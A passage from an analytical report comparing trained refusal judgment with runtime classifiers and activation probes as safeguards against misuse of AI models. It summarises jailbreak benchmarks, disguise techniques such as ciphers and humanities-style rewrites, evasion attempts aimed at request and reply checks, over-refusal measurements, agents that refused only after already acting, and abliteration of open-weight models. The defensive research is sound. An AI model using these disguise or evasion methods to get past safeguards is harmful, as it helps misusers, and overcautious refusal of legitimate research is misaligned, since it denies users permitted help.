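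Another researcher, who was planning experiments on bird flu, spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weaker models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic thinks this considerably limited the help the researcher got. In two other cases, the classifiers mostly didn't interfere as researchers redesigned toxins and venoms, because they were built to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't be the only safeguard for such research, and that only vetted users should have access to the strongest biological capabilities.

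Except for one case of copying Claude's abilities, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was new and was unavailable for part of June. Like other companies' misuse reports, this one leaves out any misuse the investigators didn't discover.

### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". The classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models, according to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues more generally that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they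 test them.

The decision shows how heavily Anthropic relies on the runtime layer. If it thought the models' trained judgment was enough for public release, weak classifiers wouldn't have justified a delay that Amodei calls costly. The decision also shows that classifiers that can quickly be made to block a known jailbreak may still not be ready for a more capable model.

Amodei doesn't say in the quoted passage what standard the classifiers must meet, so outsiders can't judge how far they fell short. A target such as the minimum expert hours or money needed to produce a useful jailbreak would be easier to check. The pause doesn't affect models already available, and attackers can turn to a competitor's model, as the biology platform did.

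## Which approach holds up as models become more capable

Anthropic's release pause suggests that a safeguard can become inadequate simply because the models it protects become more capable. Whether developers keep facing this problem depends on which safeguards improve along with the model and which have to catch up. There is a plausible argument for each approach, but both arguments are weaker than they first appear.

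### Why a stronger model might judge better

The argument for trained judgment has three premises:

- Seeing through a disguise takes the same understanding as answering the disguised request.
- A more capable model has more of that understanding.
- Training can make the model use its understanding when it decides whether to help.

If all three are true, trained judgment should improve with each generation of models.

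The claim about shared understanding is true of disguises that the model has to undo. If someone scatters a harmful question through a long text or writes it in cipher, the model can't answer usefully until it has worked out the question, and by then it knows enough to refuse. Similarly, in the poisoning scene, a model that can put a working method into the chemist's dialogue can probably also tell that the method works.

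But a model can fulfill some disguised requests without seeing through the disguise. It can write the data thief's backup script without recognizing the theft, or write an exploit without knowing whether a security tester or a thief is asking. A more capable model would write a better exploit but still wouldn't know who was asking.

More capable models understand more, but they also give attackers more ways to disguise a request. A model that can't read a cipher can't answer a question written in it. Once a later model can read the cipher, attackers can use it as a disguise, and the developer has another kind of text to cover in training. In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt called this kind of failure mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model's abilities extend to text that its safety training didn't reach. They also described competing objectives, which arise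 because developers train a model to be both helpful and safe. When an attacker writes a request that sets these goals against each other, greater ability doesn't determine which one the model follows.

The last premise is the weakest. The models whose own reasoning led them to help card thieves could nearly always classify the same requests correctly, so having an ability doesn't ensure that a model uses it. A few dozen safety examples then restored most of the refusals, which suggests that training can get models to use the ability on openly harmful requests, but disguised requests got through several times as often as openly harmful ones.

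### Why a separate judge might keep up

The argument for runtime layers also has three premises:

- Judging a request is a narrower job than answering it.
- A developer can train and update a judge without changing the answering model.
- The judge need not share the answering model's faults.

If these are true, a small, specialised judge could protect a much more capable model, and the developer could improve the judge whenever attackers found a weakness.

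There is good evidence that judging can be easier than answering. A guard can recognise that a reply gives instructions for making a poison without being able to write them itself, and a monitor with 2 billion parameters followed split tasks nearly as well as one with 27 billion. Judging becomes less reliable when the answering model can decode a disguise that the judge can't. WildGuard caught nearly all the plainly worded harmful requests in one set but missed most of them when they were disguised as code or formal logic, even though the models it protected could often still answer them.

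Checking the reply helps because an attacker needs a usable answer. The attacker can ask for an encoded reply, but replying in code made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate. A stronger model might lose less accuracy, which would make this disguise more attractive to attackers.

The premise about separate updates holds up best, since developers have repeatedly retrained classifiers to stop a new attack. But training the judge on known attacks doesn't necessarily help it detect the next one. A developer can build the judge from a stronger model, but that costs more to run. A cascade keeps that cost down only if the cheap first check flags the cases that need the expensive one.

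Language models from different companies can still share faults. In the experiments on failure correlation, they missed many of the same cases.

A simple model shows how a gap in understanding can undo both safeguards. Let u be the share of disguises that the answering model understands well enough to answer, and t the share of those that it has learned to refuse. Let v be the share that the guard understands. Assume that the answering model understands everything the guard does, that the guard blocks every disguise it understands, and that the model refuses the same share of the rest. Then

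share of attacks that succeed = (u − v) × (1 − t)

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Model understands (u) | Guard understands (v) | Model refuses (t) | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60% | 50% | 80% | 2% |
| Stronger model, same guard and refusal share | 90% | 50% | 80% | 8% |
| Stronger model, better training | 90% | 50% | 95% | 2% |
| Stronger model, better guard | 90% | 80% | 80% | 2% |

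In the second row, attacks succeed four times as often, even though neither safeguard got worse. The developer can bring the rate back to 2% by improving either one. The argument for trained judgment is that t will rise with u, perhaps with some help from training, while the argument for runtime layers is that a developer can raise v cheaply enough to keep up.

### Whether probes improve with the model

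Activation probes might avoid the gap. If a stronger model represents a disguised purpose more clearly, a probe can detect it more easily, and the developer doesn't have to build a stronger judge. The probe could also detect a purpose that the model represents but fails to act on.

Yong and Bach's work partly supports this idea, because the activations they studied tracked how harmful the model judged a request to be. But that signal weakened once the model had made an excuse for the user, so a probe could have missed it. Stories also fooled Kramár and colleagues' improved probe more often than they fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier. A model may be able to work out a request's purpose when asked, even if it doesn't represent that purpose in a form that a simple probe can read.

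A developer could test whether probes improve with the model by training the same kind of probe on several generations of its models. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the claim is still mostly a reasonable guess. Probes also lack some of the independence that makes a separate judge attractive, since each new model needs a new probe.

IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is nevertheless building monitors with Nvidia that check a model's activations for harmful intent.

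### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

A model that has learned in training to use its understanding should still refuse a harmful request rewritten in an unusual style. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests from AILuminate, a standard collection of harmful prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the requests as humanities exercises in five styles, such as analysing a story or settling a theological debate. Each exercise kept the original harmful goal, and a complete answer would serve it.

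The researchers sent each exercise to 31 models as a single message, without tailoring it to any model. The success rate rose from 3.84% for the original requests to about 55% for the rewritten ones. The rate for rewritten requests varied by style, from 36.8% to 64.7%.

Those rates probably overstate the danger. Three language models graded the replies without seeing the requests, under instructions to label doubtful cases unsafe. Election advice was the category with the highest success rate, at 69%, and a bad answer about elections is usually much less dangerous than one about weapons. Still, strict grading is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large, because the same standard applied to replies to the original requests.

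If greater capability were enough to prevent unsafe replies, a developer's larger models should give fewer of them than its smaller ones. The table shows how often each model in eight such pairs gave an unsafe reply to the rewritten requests.

| Developer | Smaller model | Unsafe replies | Larger model | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
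| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.5% | GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| OpenAI (open weights) | GPT-OSS 20B | 59.5% | GPT-OSS 120B | 55.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 27B | 29.3% | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small | 65.2% | Mistral Large | 79.8% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout | 61.5% | Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6% |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Mini | 72.0% | Seed 2.0 Lite | 62.5% |

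The larger model did better in four pairs and worse in four. The smallest differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a general advantage for larger models. At Anthropic, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Opus, with an unsafe reply rate of 9.2%. The differences between developers were much bigger, so how a developer protects a model evidently matters more than its size. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave unsafe replies nearly five times as often as Opus 4.6, although both were among the most capable models tested.

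Galisai and colleagues tested the models through ordinary public interfaces, so some of that protection may have come from a runtime layer rather than training. The results for Anthropic's models hint at this. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gave no unsafe replies to about 45 rewritten requests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although such requests succeeded slightly more often than others across all models. In the benchmark's "cyber offence" group, which consists of privacy and intellectual property violations, Opus gave unsafe replies to 26.3% of requests and Sonnet to 13.8%. Anthropic's classifiers cover weapons, so they may have stopped attacks that the models alone would have missed.

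The three judging models were also among the 31 models tested. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each gave unsafe replies to about 74% of the rewritten requests, but the researchers still relied on both to identify unsafe replies. If the two models did this reliably, a model that often answers disguised requests unsafely can still be useful for checking outputs, perhaps because a helpful reply is often less disguised than the request.

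In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tried to identify which part of a company's safeguards fails. They assumed that a service has four checkpoints, two for requests and two for replies, with one of each pair looking for suspicious wording and the other for the intent behind it. They designed 13 evasion techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and ran 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

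When each attack was counted as either a success or a failure, 22.6% succeeded. A weighted score that also counted partial leaks of harmful information came to 52.7%. On that score, attacks on the check of a request's wording reached only 13%, while attacks on the two checks of replies reached 72% to 79%. Like the humanities results, these suggest that safeguards work best when the harm is visible in the words.

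However, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju could observe the services only from outside, so their four checkpoints are a hypothesis. An attack meant to get past a reply filter also has to persuade the model to write the reply, so it could succeed because the model's trained judgment is poor or because the filter is weak or missing. The result therefore isn't good evidence that output checks are weaker than input checks. The weighted score is also hard to interpret for GPT-5, because OpenAI trained that model to give safe partial answers, and the score may count some of them as leaks.

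Both experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. If a future model scores well on the humanities exercises, researchers will need to invent another unfamiliar style to test whether its judgment has improved more generally.

### Comparing refusals with intelligence

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index covering 56 models. Four of the index's five evaluations are based on public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

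The original *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) paired 500 adversarial requests about weapons, political violence and crime with harmless requests on similar subjects. It scored 26 models from 0 to 100 for risk and for refusing the harmless requests, with lower scores being better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.1 for risk and 21.8 for wrong refusals, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.1 and 0.06. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer harmless requests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had a much higher risk score, so progress in capability didn't guarantee progress in safety.

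The Safety Index also counts both kinds of error. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight because the harms are serious. If refusals had two-thirds of the weight in a weighted average, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7, the same as a model that refused 90% and answered 98%. Someone choosing between the two would need to see the separate rates.

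The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The first version leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgment or depends heavily on context, so it excludes cases like the network tester's request. Artificial Analysis plans to add more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks.

Artificial Analysis also plots the Safety Index and the refusal rate against intelligence. These plots don't fairly compare models' trained judgment, because the company tested proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include runtime layers, and ran open-weight models on local computers without safety classifiers. Even if more intelligent models refused more harmful requests, that wouldn't show that their trained judgment was better. The setup is a reasonable way to simulate what a motivated attacker would face, which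 is the purpose of the index.

If a proprietary model refuses 85% of harmful requests by itself and its developer's classifiers block two-thirds of the rest, the service stops 95%. An open-weight model that refuses 88% by itself would rank lower, even though its trained judgment is better.

The most capable models are also the ones tested with their runtime layers. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best open-weight model scored 46 on its Intelligence Index, 12 points behind the leading proprietary model. Refusals could therefore rise with intelligence across the whole chart even if capability had no effect on trained judgment.

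One way to reduce the problem is to compare open-weight models only with each other, since Artificial Analysis lists them separately. They all ran without classifiers, so differences in their scores must come from the models themselves, though developers' training methods also differ. Another way is to separate refusals the model wrote from those the service imposed, a breakdown Artificial Analysis also provides.

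That breakdown still can't show how much each layer contributed. If a runtime service blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 35 of the 40 that get through, the breakdown attributes most of the refusals to the service. But the model might have refused all 60 blocked requests too, in which case the service would have added nothing.

The route used to access a model can greatly affect how often requests are refused. *RefusalBench* sent identical biology prompts to 19 models in May 2026, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere, an increase that would turn a 10% refusal rate into 70%. The estimate is uncertain, and a more cautious calculation gave a range of about 6 to 78 times. But 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, and the researchers concluded that the effect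 came more from the access route than from the models' weights.

A high refusal rate isn't a sign of good judgment either. RefusalBench measures discrimination with Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing. On the leaderboard that appliedscientific hosts, Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of prompts but had a J of only 0.09. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost nothing and scored 0.01. Grok 4.20 had the best discrimination in the May results, but it gave unsafe replies to 77.2% of the humanities exercises. A model can therefore be good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when they are stated plainly and still be easy to mislead with a disguise.

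Large differences remain among current proprietary models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 49 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* credits the best results in FAR.AI's July test of jailbreak costs to more than a year of investment in layered defences. That explains the results better than capability does, but it leaves unclear which layer contributed most.

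### Models that anyone can download

When a developer releases a model's weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to add runtime intent analysis. Trained judgment is therefore the only one of the two safeguards that the developer can give to every user.

The quality of that safeguard varies widely between models. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes a December test by Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents in an isolated environment. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The lowest rate was 3.6%, for Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines, and the highest was 44.2%, for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Inkling 2 Small is sold as the small model in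 its family, so a model did not have to be large to achieve a low rate.

When a request counted as successful if any of the five attempts worked, the average success rate rose to 28.8%, and the rate for M3.1 Flash rose to 68.3%. If the attempts had been independent, M3.1 Flash's rate would have been about 95%. Retrying helps attackers less than it would if attempts were independent, because a model tends to keep refusing some requests and keep accepting others.

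Models that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing something. Reflecting before acting may prevent harm, or models that are about to refuse may just tend to start with words. More worryingly, in 29.5% of cases the model refused only after it had taken an action. An outside check on the agent's tools could have stopped that action, but someone misusing their own copy of a model has no reason to install one.

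Such a person can also remove the trained judgment. CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre, argues that people can probably strip the guardrails from any open-weight model, which could make a release catastrophically irreversible. Its article discusses "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing requests. This is possible because, as Dhahbi and Thimmaraju point out, safety mechanisms suppress harmful knowledge without removing it. Only one skilled person has to do this, because others can download the altered model. Its users don't need to disguise their requests, so better recognition of disguises no longer offers protection.

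A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can use both approaches much as a proprietary developer would, because the customers can't alter the weights or switch off the filters. The company can also retrain the model for its own purposes. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia on evaluating open-weight models and choosing controls for them. Nvidia's new tools let companies test a model, apply safety training and then test it again.

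Attackers can still choose a host with weaker protection or run the model themselves. CTC at West Point therefore suggests testing a model's resistance to abliteration before release and extending legal obligations to companies that host models. Hosting rules could restore runtime checks for people who lack the hardware to run a large model, but not for anyone who has it. The most capable open-weight models are still behind the best proprietary ones, so the most dangerous abilities should reach them later. Once open-weight models have those abilities, neither approach can reliably keep them from someone who controls the weights.
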